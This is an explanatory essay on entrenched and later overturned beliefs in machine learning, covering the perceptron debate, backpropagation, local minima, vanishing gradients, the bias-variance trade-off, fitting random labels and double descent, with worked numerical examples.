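# How wrong technical beliefs became entrenched in machine learning and what eventually overturned them

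## What an entrenched belief is and how to recognise one

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get their behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer writes out. Most of what people now call artificial intelligence comes from it. Its researchers rely on many practical beliefs about how large to make a model, which training tricks help and why, and what a high test score means. They pick these beliefs up from colleagues, courses and earlier papers, and work from them without rechecking each one. This is mostly sensible, since rechecking everything would leave little time for new work. Several times, though, the beliefs were wrong, and researchers kept building on them for years.

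An entrenched belief is a technical claim that most of a field treats as settled and builds on without testing it again. Many entrenched beliefs are probably true, but the false ones look the same to the people who hold them. Knowing how a model is trained makes it easier to see where false beliefs can arise.

### How training works

Suppose someone wants to predict a flat's monthly rent from its floor area and has two examples to learn from, a 50-square-metre flat that rents for €1,000 and an 80-square-metre flat that rents for €1,500. The simplest model multiplies the area by one parameter, w, which is a number that training adjusts. With areas in tens of square metres and rents in hundreds of euros, the model predicts 5w for the small flat and 8w for the large one, and the right answers are 10 and 15.

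Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is, which researchers call the loss. A common choice is the average squared error:

L(w) = ½[(5w − 10)² + (8w − 15)²]

If w starts at 1, the predictions are 5 and 8 and the loss is 37. The slope of L at that point is −81, so raising w will lower the loss. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each parameter a little way downhill. Each step subtracts from w the slope times a small number called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step takes w from 1 to 1.81 and the loss drops to 0.59. A second step brings w to 1.90 and the loss to 0.15. The best possible value of w is about 1.91, where the loss is still 0.14 because no single price per square metre fits both flats.

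Hyperparameters are settings that someone chooses before training starts, such as the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples in each step). These choices matter a great deal. At a learning rate of 0.03, for example, the first step overshoots to 3.43, the loss jumps from 37 to about 103, and every further step increases it.

A neural network is trained the same way, but with millions or billions of parameters, arranged in layers that feed into one another. The total number of arithmetic operations in the training run is its compute, which researchers count in FLOPs. Nobody can plot the loss for a large network and see why a learning rate fails, as anybody can for the two flats, so people rely on rules of thumb and on stories about why the rules work.

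A low loss on two flats is also poor evidence of the loss on a third. The standard remedy, described in *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019), is to split the data. Researchers fit the parameters on a training set, choose hyperparameters using a validation set, and leave the test set untouched until all tuning is over, so that the final score is a fair estimate of performance on new data. When many groups compare their models on the same fixed test set, it becomes a benchmark. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces this practice to the late 1980s, when a graduate student, David Aha, set up a public repository of datasets. Researchers could then compare results on the same data, and communities formed around the shared datasets.

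### Explanations, recommendations and readings of a score

A technical belief can be wrong about why a method works, what to do, or what a measurement shows. These kinds of error are discovered in different ways.

Suppose a programmer enters areas in tens of square metres because, with plain square metres, a learning rate of 0.01 would make training diverge at once. The programmer recommends this rescaling to others and says it works because computers handle small numbers more accurately. That explanation is false. Rescaling helps because smaller inputs make the slope less steep, so the same learning rate produces a much shorter step. But everyone who follows the advice gets good results, which seem to support the explanation. To show that it is false, someone has to test the supposed cause separately from the method, for instance by leaving the areas in square metres and dividing the learning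 rate by a hundred. Training then works despite the large numbers. Few people have a reason to run that experiment, since the method already works.

A wrong recommendation does harm, though the harm may go unnoticed. Someone who never sets the learning rate above 0.001 will still fit the two flats well, but will take nearly fifty steps instead of the two it takes at 0.01. Because nothing breaks, the waste shows only when somebody tries the alternative, and few people can afford to try it on a training run that costs millions.

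People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct score. Suppose the model, trained on more flats, predicts the rents of unseen flats in the same city to within a few per cent, and its maker concludes that it can value housing. Repeating the measurement will only confirm the score. The conclusion fails when someone tests the model in another town.

A belief is overturned when someone shows it to be false or unsupported in the range where people used it. A claim can lose its evidence without anyone proving the opposite. If new results only narrow a belief, it is refined. Suppose a price per square metre fits city flats but not country houses. It is refined if people had applied it only to flats, but overturned for country houses if agents had been pricing those with it too. How long the correction takes depends on the sustaining conditions, which are the circumstances that let a wrong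 belief last, and six of these recur.

### How to find out what a field believed

The definition turns on what most of a field treats as settled, and that is surprisingly hard to observe.

The most direct evidence that a belief is entrenched is a statement in a paper that it is generally accepted. Researchers have described the linear explanation of adversarial examples (inputs changed so slightly that people see no difference, yet the model's answer changes) this way. Such a statement can be dated and comes from people who knew the field, but people who attack a view or build on it gain if everyone seems to hold it. Chang and Lipson describe seven myths as commonly believed, including that researchers do not tune their models on test data. They argue from incentives that researchers do, since nobody bothers to write up a method with a worse test score, and their evidence that anyone believed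 otherwise is what beginners' courses teach.

Published training recipes are better evidence of conviction than what researchers say, because the researchers spent money on them. If one group after another picks the same hyperparameters or model size, they are acting on a shared belief. But a recipe is weak evidence of their reasons, because they may have copied a default without holding any view on it. In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2019) argue that the field's moves from one approach to another rest on hidden values, which researchers accept by default because they are hidden.

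Surveys don't quite settle whether a belief is entrenched, because researchers can misjudge what their colleagues believe. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked people in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, whether they agreed with a list of contested statements and how many of their colleagues would. One statement was that existing techniques, given enough computing power and data, would be sufficient to solve any important practical problem in the field. Respondents guessed that 47% would agree, but 17% did, the largest gap in the survey. The people who called themselves completely confident made the largest errors on average.

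Michael and colleagues took the idea from a survey of philosophers, whose organisers suspected that the received wisdom in a field is "based on what most people think most people think". A field can treat a claim as settled, with papers presupposing it and young researchers reluctant to challenge it, even when most people privately doubt it. So "entrenched" has to describe how a field treats a claim, which is slightly different from what a poll of private opinion measures.

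Polls of researchers also have simpler problems, such as low response rates and unrepresentative samples. Michael and colleagues heard from 327 people, about 5% of those who qualified. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 37% of respondents had learned of the survey through Twitter. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 authors in the summer of 2024 and received 4,260 usable answers, roughly 4%. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) left the topic out of its invitations, which removes one reason for enthusiasts to reply more often than others, but only 6.2% of those invited took part.

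The wording of a survey question can shift the answers by decades. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. As a group, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date moved to 2116, though the two questions describe nearly the same event. The form of the question also mattered. On the question about tasks, respondents who were given a probability and asked for a year put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who were given a year and asked for a probability put it 34 years away.

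O'Donovan and colleagues object to this style of question, which they think hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. They asked instead what one thing worried people most about AI, and 3% named a threat to human existence. Grace and colleagues had found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Both results can be true of the same people, since someone can see a one-in-ten chance of disaster and still worry more about something else. But a writer who quotes only one result can make AI researchers seem either very worried about extinction or barely worried at all.

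For older beliefs, there is often no survey. AI Impacts says in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* that its survey series, which includes the 2023 survey, began in 2016. Its questions are about how fast AI will advance and what will follow, so a historian would learn little from them about why researchers thought a training method worked.

Textbooks provide evidence from further back, but they record what teachers thought safe to pass on, usually some years late, and only for the community that used them. *Between the Booms*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of AI, reports that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s, even though work on them continued, much of it in engineering schools among people who called their subject pattern recognition. A historian who read only the AI textbooks would wrongly conclude that the idea had been abandoned.

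Other people have already written histories of the field, and Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog collected more than 40 of them in *The Missing Interdiscipline* and sorted them into six genres. Popular histories, mostly by practitioners, concentrate on work the writers were involved in. Reflective essays often skip peer review, so nobody challenges the author's slant. Literature surveys are rigorous about who published what but do little else, and studies that count papers or citations can reveal a trend without explaining it. Philosophers and social scientists write with more distance but tend to lose technical readers. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog blame much of this on the lack of contact between the field and trained historians.

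They also describe a difficulty particular to such a young field, where the people writing its history often took part in it. On a mailing list for neural network researchers, one participant dismissed the historical papers of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a well-known figure in the field, because he was "part of history, not a historian". Another suggested leaving the matter to historians a hundred years from now. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog reply that machine learning may never stop being contemporary. They seem right, and a participant's memoir is still decent evidence of what that participant thought, though much weaker evidence of what everyone else did.

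### Hindsight and the missing successes

Once a belief has been overturned, the early evidence against it looks stronger than it did at the time. A contrary result from ten years earlier reads like a refutation that everybody ignored, but it may have been one of dozens of odd findings, most of which came to nothing.

Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and the research on it is more mixed than its reputation suggests. In 1977 Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people who already knew an experiment's outcome judged that outcome more likely than people who did not. *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one repeat, with 608 participants, which found a moderate effect (0.40 standard deviations). For Fischhoff's original 1975 experiment, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication,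 with 890 participants, and two later failures.

It is even less clear whether scientists show hindsight bias about their own predictions. Many reformers of science recommend preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before they see the data, partly to guard against this bias. Blank, Bernstein and colleagues tested this in *Preregistration and hindsight bias* and found no connection. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports that among 351 people presenting posters at conferences, those who had preregistered found their results about as expected as the others did (a correlation of −0.01). Blank and colleagues conclude that psychologists have overestimated how general the bias is. That conclusion goes a little beyond the data, because the result would also fit a bias that preregistration does not reduce.

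Historians should rely on dated documents. *Between the Booms* describes an interview its author conducted as a student in 1994 with the AI group at Manchester University, whose professor named neural networks as the most recent of the field's few successes. Rereading the interview decades later shocked the author, who by then knew that neural networks went back to the 1950s. Memory alone would probably have supplied the later view. The same caution applies to the NeurIPS workshop announced in *Retrospectives*, where researchers write about what readers of their old papers should now know. Researchers who volunteer the flaws in their own work deserve a hearing, but they are writing after the fact. Before blaming a field for overlooking a contrary result, a historian should check that it was in print, that it covered the range in question, and that a reader at the time could have seen the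 conflict.

The other trap is selection bias, since mistakes make good stories and attract papers. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers and found similar complaints about evaluation across subfields, with advances that often disappeared on closer inspection. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) describes many of the field's bad habits as cyclical. Both papers are useful, but neither can show how often shared beliefs fail, because that requires counting the ones that held up.

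The gap also undermines attempts to learn from the failures. Suppose a field has 100 shared beliefs, of which 10 are wrong, and 9 of those 10 rest on a single early experiment whose design everyone copied. Whether copying is a sign of error depends on how many of the 90 true beliefs also rest on one. If 81 do, the proportion is 90% in both groups, and copying is no sign of error. If only 27 do, then 9 of the 36 copied beliefs are wrong, or 25% against 10% overall, and copying is a fair reason for suspicion. A collection of failures leaves out the true beliefs, so it can't show which case holds.

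Cases where a doubtful practice survived a test are therefore useful, and Chang and Lipson recount one. For years researchers had chosen the best models by their scores on the public test set of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, which the rules about locked test sets forbid. In 2018 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set from the same source of images and ran 30 models on it. Every model did worse, by roughly 4 to 15 percentage points, but none moved more than four places in the ranking. The best models lost the least, with the top scorer falling from 97.1% to 93.0% and the lowest from 82.0% to 68.9%. If the high scores had come mainly from tuning on the old test set, one would expect the best models to lose the most. The old scores overestimated accuracy on new photographs, but they put the models in very nearly the right order.

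## The belief that large neural networks could not be trained and would overfit, 1969–2019

For most of the fifty years after 1969, many researchers thought working on large neural networks was a waste of effort. At first they doubted that anyone could train a network with several layers. Later they also expected that a network with more parameters than training examples would overfit, meaning it would memorise the examples and do badly on new ones. Both beliefs grew out of correct mathematics about simpler models.

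### What Minsky and Papert proved

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s, was an early neural network that learned to classify images. Its output unit multiplied each input by an adjustable weight, added up the results and answered 1 if the total exceeded a threshold. Take a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, it computes AND. But no weights make it compute XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one input is 1, because four conditions would have to hold at once:

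- inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t
- inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t
- inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t
- inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least 0, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t and the fourth condition fails.

A network can compute XOR with one hidden unit between input and output. The hidden unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. With weights of 1 on the direct inputs, the output unit's totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the correct outputs.

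Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT analysed much more than XOR in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. The machines they studied had a fixed first layer of detectors, each covering part of an image, and a single layer of adjustable weights that combined the detectors' outputs. They proved that such a machine can tell whether an image has an odd number of black dots only if at least one detector covers the whole image. They also proved that if every detector covers only a small patch, no weights will let the machine tell whether a figure is in one piece.

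The proof about figures repeats the XOR argument on a larger scale. It uses a long figure in two pieces. A change at either end would join them, but making both changes leaves two pieces. No detector covers both ends, so if the left change adds a to the total and the right change adds b, both together add a + b. To classify the figures correctly, the total must start at or below the threshold and rise above it after either change alone. Then a and b are both positive, so the total after both changes is higher still, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece.

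These theorems cover machines with one layer of adjustable weights. For machines with more such layers, Minsky and Papert had only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem.

*Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024) gives good reasons to doubt the popular story that Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* surprised the field by showing that perceptrons can't compute XOR. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that networks of threshold units can compute any logical function, and Minsky's 1954 thesis described networks for particular functions. Researchers knew how to wire a multilayer network by hand, but not how to train one.

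### How the controversy closed

Researchers had tried to train more than one layer. In an interview quoted by Liu, Bernard Widrow, who built a rival machine at Stanford, said that his group "would have given our eye teeth" for a way to adapt two layers at once. Widrow's units switched sharply between two values, so a small change in an early weight usually did not change the output, and gradient descent had no slope to follow. Nils Nilsson, who worked on neural networks at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), says in Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* that the field declined mainly because it lacked a training method.

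Mikel Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the participants, gives more weight to who was left to defend neural networks. By 1969 Widrow was applying the same mathematics to antennas and telephone lines. SRI's money for neural networks had run out in 1966, and the group had turned to robots and to symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons but could not get a large grant, and he died in 1971. His colleague David Block published a reply in 1970, objecting that perceptron researchers had only ever regarded the one-layer machine as a first step. By then symbolic AI had close ties to the new digital computers and the support of ARPA, the defence agency with the largest research budgets. On Olazaran's account, this is how a theorem about one-layer networks came to be treated as a verdict on neural networks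 in general, although that conclusion did not follow from the theorem.

Minsky and Papert, who wrote the book, disagreed about the role of funding. The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* reprints a fable by Papert in which two sister sciences compete for the defence agency's funds, and Minsky and Papert try to murder one sister on behalf of the other. Minsky told Olazaran that the story about the agency was a myth and that the real problem was a shortage of good ideas. The failed attempts at Stanford and SRI support Minsky's view that good ideas were scarce. They explain why people were discouraged, but not why so many treated an open question as settled.

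### Backpropagation and the fear of local minima

The missing method was backpropagation, which is the chain rule of calculus carried out in an efficient order. It needs units whose output changes smoothly, such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve s that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose a network has one unit in each of two hidden layers, so that h₁ = s(w₁x), h₂ = s(w₂h₁) and the prediction is w₃h₂. The slope of the loss with respect to the first weight is then a product:

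(slope of the loss with respect to the prediction) × w₃ × s′(w₂h₁) × w₂ × s′(w₁x) × x

Here s′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The calculation works backwards from the output, reusing each partial product for the layer before. In a network with many units per layer, it also sums the contributions of all the paths.

Paul Werbos worked out backpropagation for a doctoral thesis in the early 1970s. According to recollections collected by Liu, Minsky declined to get involved because biologists held that a neuron either fires or doesn't, and nobody would believe two outsiders who said otherwise. The method reached a wide audience only in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on it in *Nature*.

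Hinton had also doubted backpropagation, and had told a colleague that it would get stuck in local minima, points from which every small step raises the loss even though a lower point exists elsewhere. He first tested it on a network that had to pass eight different signals through three hidden units, and the weights didn't form the tidy binary code he expected. He was about to give up when he saw that the error was zero. Minsky and Papert also raised the local minima objection in the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, and warned that success on small problems proved little about large ones.

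In the 1990s researchers found a method that avoided the problem, the support vector machine. It is a kernel method, so it compares examples using a similarity function chosen in advance and learns only how much each training example should count. Its loss has a single valley, so training always reaches the bottom. Patrice Simard, Dave Steinkraus and John Platt wrote in a 2003 paper that by 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a conference founded largely for neural network research, had noticed that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" were more likely to be.

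This preference was reasonable for much of the work at the time. With a few thousand examples, kernel methods often did as well as neural networks and took less tuning. But there was also evidence against it, including from commercial use. Bell Labs had trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, and NCR put the technology into its cheque-reading machines in 1996, according to Communications of the ACM. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt themselves reached 0.4% error on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, compared with about 0.6% for the best support vector machine in their comparison. Both successes used convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a sceptic could still regard them as a special case.

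### Unsupervised pretraining and vanishing gradients

Interest in deep networks, those with many layers, revived in 2006, when Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a way to train them in stages. First they trained each layer, without labels, to model the output of the layer below. Then they adjusted the whole network using labels. On a version of MNIST that left out how the pixels were arranged, their network had an error rate of 1.25%, against 1.4% for a support vector machine and about 1.5% for an ordinary network.

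Researchers called the first stage unsupervised pretraining, and for several years most of them thought deep networks needed it. The usual explanation was that pretraining placed the network close to a good minimum that ordinary training could not find. Because the method worked, few people had reason to ask whether bad minima were the problem.

Sepp Hochreiter had identified a different problem, vanishing gradients, in his 1991 diploma thesis. The slope of the loss with respect to an early weight is a product that includes one factor of s′, the sigmoid's slope, for every layer above that weight, and s′ is never more than ¼. With ten such layers and weights near 1, the product is at most about (¼)¹⁰, or one millionth. The early weights barely change, and the loss stops improving long before the early layers have learned anything. From the loss alone, this looks just like a local minimum.

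In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed that part of the remedy was to choose the random starting weights more carefully. Suppose each unit adds up 100 inputs, and the starting weights have a typical size of 0.05. Random contributions partly cancel, so the typical size of the sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Each layer therefore multiplies the signal by √100 × 0.05, or one half, and after ten layers about a thousandth of it is left. With weights of typical size 0.1, the signal keeps its strength. The same arithmetic applies to the slopes passed backward through the network.

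Rectified linear units also helped. They output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so an active unit has a slope of 1, and stacking active units does not shrink the product of their slopes. In 2011 Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio found that networks of these units gained little or nothing from pretraining when labelled data were plentiful.

Graphics processors removed another obstacle to training deep networks. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues used them to train a network with five hidden layers and about 12 million weights by plain backpropagation. It reached 0.35% error on MNIST, which showed that a deep network could be trained well from a random start. The result can't be fairly compared with the 1.25% from 2006, because Cireşan's group enlarged the training set with distorted copies of the digits.

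The result that convinced most of the field came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network with 60 million parameters in the contest built on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they had left out unsupervised pretraining to keep things simple but still expected it to help, so even they had not quite given up the belief in pretraining. A narrower version of that belief survives, since pretraining without labels does help when labelled examples are scarce.

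### Saddle points, and the bad minima that do exist

None of this explained why gradient descent so seldom got stuck. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues gave an explanation based on the number of dimensions. At a flat point, the loss curves either up or down in each direction, and the point is a minimum only if the loss curves up in every direction. If an independent coin toss decided each direction's curvature, a flat point in 100 dimensions would be a minimum about once in 10³⁰ cases. Nearly all the others would be saddle points, where at least one direction leads down.

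The directions in a real network aren't independent, so Dauphin and colleagues relied on results from statistical physics about random functions of many variables. In those functions, flat points with a high loss almost always have a direction in which the loss falls, and local minima have losses close to the lowest possible. The group then examined flat points in small networks trained on images and found that those with a higher loss had a larger share of downward directions. Saddle points can slow training badly because the loss barely changes around them, but training can still escape. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that real networks behave like random functions, for which the tests on small networks provide only limited support.

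Some people went on to claim that neural networks have no bad local minima, but Micah Goldblum and colleagues proved this false in *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019). An XOR example shows how such a minimum can arise. If a network's rectified linear units have large enough positive biases, every unit is active for all four inputs and passes its input straight through, so the whole network computes a linear function. The best linear fit to XOR predicts ½ for every input, with an average squared error of ¼. Once the network reaches this fit, small changes to the weights leave every unit active, so it remains linear and cannot improve, although other weights would bring the error to zero.

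Goldblum and colleagues also found bad minima in practice by training networks from unusual starting values. Bad minima therefore do exist, as researchers had feared, but ordinary training ends up in them less often than they had thought.

### The bias–variance curve

The 2012 network had about fifty parameters for every training image, and by the textbooks of the time it should have overfitted. The reasoning behind that expectation begins with an exact formula. Suppose the true value at some input is f, and an observation there is y = f + e, where e is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A model trained on a random sample predicts g. Another sample would have given another g, so let m be the average over samples. Then

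y − g = e + (f − m) + (m − g)

Square both sides and take the average. The cross terms vanish, because e and m − g both average zero and the new noise is independent of the training sample. That leaves

average squared error = σ² + (f − m)² + average of (m − g)²

The middle term is the squared bias, the error that remains no matter how many samples one averages over. The last term is the variance, which measures how much the prediction depends on the particular examples in the sample.

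Adding parameters lets a model fit f more closely, which lowers the bias, but it also lets the model fit the noise. For least squares with p parameters and n examples, the variance averages pσ²/n over the training inputs. If n = 20, σ² = 1 and the squared bias is 2/p, the squared bias and variance add up to 1.1 with 2 parameters, 0.63 with 6, and 1.1 with 20. Plotted against p, this sum is U-shaped, and the modeller's job is to find the p that minimizes it.

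Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a standard textbook's warning that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly", and say this view is still widely accepted. The bias-variance formula for squared error is an identity, but the expression for the variance applies only to least squares with no more parameters than examples. People who used the U-shaped curve of test error against model size to judge neural networks with far more parameters than examples were applying it outside the range where anyone had derived it.

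### Networks that fit random labels

When large networks did well anyway, the usual explanation was regularisation, meaning any measure that discourages a model from fitting noise. Examples include penalising large weights and adding cropped or recoloured copies of the training images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested that explanation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one, then trained standard networks on the result without changing any hyperparameter.

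A small version of Inception, a convolutional network, was trained on 50,000 images with random labels. With 1.65 million parameters, it reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing gives. The same network trained on the true labels, without regularisation, also reached 100% on the training set but scored 85.75% on the test set. Adding a weight penalty and random cropping raised the test score to 89.05%. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels drawn from a thousand categories.

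Regularisation added about three points of test accuracy, so it could not be the main reason the network worked on new images. Size couldn't be the reason either, since it was the same in both runs while the gap between training and test accuracy went from 14 points to 90. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains how these results conflict with classical theory. If the set of functions the network can learn were simple, training and test error would have to be close. Test error on random labels must be high, so training error would be high as well, but it was zero.

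The result also showed that several standard measures were useless for networks like these. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class of functions can match random yes-or-no labels, on a scale from 0 to 1. A low value guarantees that training and test error are close. A class that can match any labels scores 1, which gives no guarantee about the gap between the two errors.

The experiment is also relevant to the older belief that large networks could not be trained. If bad minima were common, one would expect training to run into them when the labels are random, yet plain gradient descent fitted random labels with only a modest increase in training time. The one exception was AlexNet, a version of the 2012 network, which failed to fit them when trained with a weight penalty.

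### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues then asked what happens to the U-shaped curve if one keeps adding parameters. They took 10,000 MNIST digits and trained a model that computes N random features of each image and fits a weight to each by least squares. As N grew, the test error fell and then rose, as in the textbook curve. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model first fitted the training data exactly and could not classify new digits. Beyond that point the error fell again, to below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent.

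An example with two flats shows why the peak comes where the number of parameters equals the number of data points. Suppose two identical flats each have a fair rent of €1,000, but one happens to rent for €1,100 and the other for €900. A model with one parameter, a constant, fits best at €1,000, the fair rent.

We now add the reading of a broken meter, which has nothing to do with rent and varies around zero with a typical size of 1. In these two flats it happens to read 0.1 and −0.1. With two parameters, a constant c and a weight w on the reading, least squares can fit both rents exactly. In thousands of euros, c + 0.1w = 1.1 and c − 0.1w = 0.9, so c = 1 and w = 1. Fitting a €100 discrepancy with a reading of only 0.1 takes a large weight, €1,000 per unit, so the model predicts €2,000 for a new flat where the meter reads 1.

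Next add a second broken meter that reads 1 in the first flat and −1 in the other. The constant is still 1, but the two weights now only have to satisfy 0.1w₁ + w₂ = 0.1, which has infinitely many solutions. The usual choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent finds it unaided if it starts from zero, because every step adds some multiple of the training inputs to the weights. Here it puts about 0.01 on the first meter and 0.10 on the second. If every further meter also reads 1 and −1 in the two training flats, the typical error on new flats goes like this:

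| Parameters | Largest weight on a meter | Typical error in a new flat's fair rent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | €0 |
| 2 | 1 | €1,000 |
| 3 | 0.10 | €100 |
| 4 | 0.05 | €71 |
| 102 | 0.001 | €10 |

Every model from the second row down fits the two rents perfectly. The larger ones do better because they spread the discrepancy over many small weights, whose effects on a new flat mostly cancel. The first meter's readings are tiny to keep the arithmetic short, but the same problem arises by chance in larger datasets. When there are as many random features as examples, some combination of the features is usually close to zero on the whole training set, and an exact fit has to give that combination a large weight.

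The one-parameter model remains the best in this example because the meters carry no information. Real features usually carry some, which is why the second descent on MNIST could end lower than the first.

Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for neural networks with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. The networks had ten outputs to fit for each digit, so the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or 50 hidden units. To get a clean curve below the peak, they started each network from the weights of the next smaller one. Without that step the results were much noisier, though the two descents were still visible.

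*Deep Double Descent* (2019), by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues, extended the finding to networks in practical use. The primer *Double Descent* notes that these included convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers, the type behind today's language models. The peak was clearest when some of the training labels were wrong. More data moves the peak towards larger models, so adding data could make a model worse. Some transformers translated worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000.

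A model with more parameters than examples is not always past the peak. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet's million images and thousand categories exactly might take about a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had, so the U-shaped curve may still describe those networks. Many language models have also not reached the peak, and the later advice to train very large ones on relatively little text was based on other evidence.

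### Earlier sightings

Belkin and colleagues offered reasons why nobody had noticed the second descent. Classical statistics mostly worked with a small, fixed set of features. Regularisation flattens the peak in test error that comes before the second descent, and so does stopping training when the test error stops improving, which was common practice. Random features had become popular because they took less computation than kernel methods, but this was true only with far fewer features than examples, so few people tried more.

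Researchers had seen this peak in test error long before Belkin. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces it back to 1989, when F. Vallet and colleagues found it in experiments with a linear classifier. Manfred Opper and colleagues derived it mathematically for certain cases in 1990, and in 2000 Robert Duin published curves on real data that look much like Belkin's. Duin and Marina Skurichina had also shown that when a classifier has as many features as examples, adding purely random features can improve it.

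It is harder to say whether the field should have known. These papers were in print and covered the relevant range, but only for linear models, and several were in physics journals. Someone training neural networks in 2005 would have had to find them and then guess that the pattern also held for neural networks. Loog and colleagues themselves say that Belkin's findings go significantly further.

Neural network researchers also had warnings from their own field that large models need not overfit. David MacKay wrote in 1995 that Bayesian statisticians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points (quoted in Wilson, 2025, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*). In 1998, Peter Bartlett proved that the error of some neural networks depends on the size of their weights rather than their number. His theorem did not cover rectified linear units, but it should have made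 people wary of judging networks by their parameter counts.

### Whether the old theory was wrong or misapplied

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that the second descent, at least outside neural networks, comes from what people plot on the horizontal axis. Belkin and colleagues had also reported double descent for decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions. They enlarged a single tree until it fitted the training data and could grow no further, then added parameters by averaging more and more trees. When Curth and colleagues varied tree size and the number of trees separately, neither gave a second descent. By switching from one to the other earlier, they could move the peak or remove it.

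The switch is harder to see in least squares. Curth and colleagues show that once parameters outnumber examples, the smallest-weights solution is equivalent to compressing the features into as many combinations as there are examples, without using the answers, and then fitting only those combinations. In the flats example, every model with two or more parameters fits just two quantities, the average rent and the difference between the rents. Extra meters only change how the model represents the difference. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against a measure of how many parameters a model effectively uses on new inputs, the double descent curves became ordinary U shapes.

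Their work also suggests why statisticians had so few chances to see the second descent. Much of the classical theory is about predicting new outcomes at the same inputs, such as this year's harvest on the fields measured last year. A model that fits its training data exactly will predict last year's harvest, noise included. Its expected squared error is the variance of last year's noise plus that of this year's, or 2σ², and adding parameters cannot change that. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) connects the whole dispute to this difference between old and new inputs.

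Wilson makes a broader claim, that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalisation at all. A model can be able to fit anything and still prefer simple fits. Wilson's example is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁵⁰ and a penalty that grows with the power. It fits simple data with a simple curve, yet it can also fit pure noise exactly, just as Zhang's networks did. Older theory covers such models through a bound that depends on the particular function learned, and not on everything the model could have learned:

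test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

P is the probability given to that function before seeing the data, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. One way to set P is to give a function that compresses to k bits a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ.

Suppose a network trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images can be compressed to 8,000 bits. With δ at 5%, its test error is at most 24 percentage points above its training error. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels can't be compressed below about 166,000 bits, because the labels take that much space. The bound then allows a gap of 107 points, which correctly guarantees nothing. Compressed size therefore distinguishes the two cases in Zhang's experiment, which Rademacher complexity could not do. Wilson cites an actual calculation of this kind, which bounds the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters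 at 16.6%, with 95% confidence.

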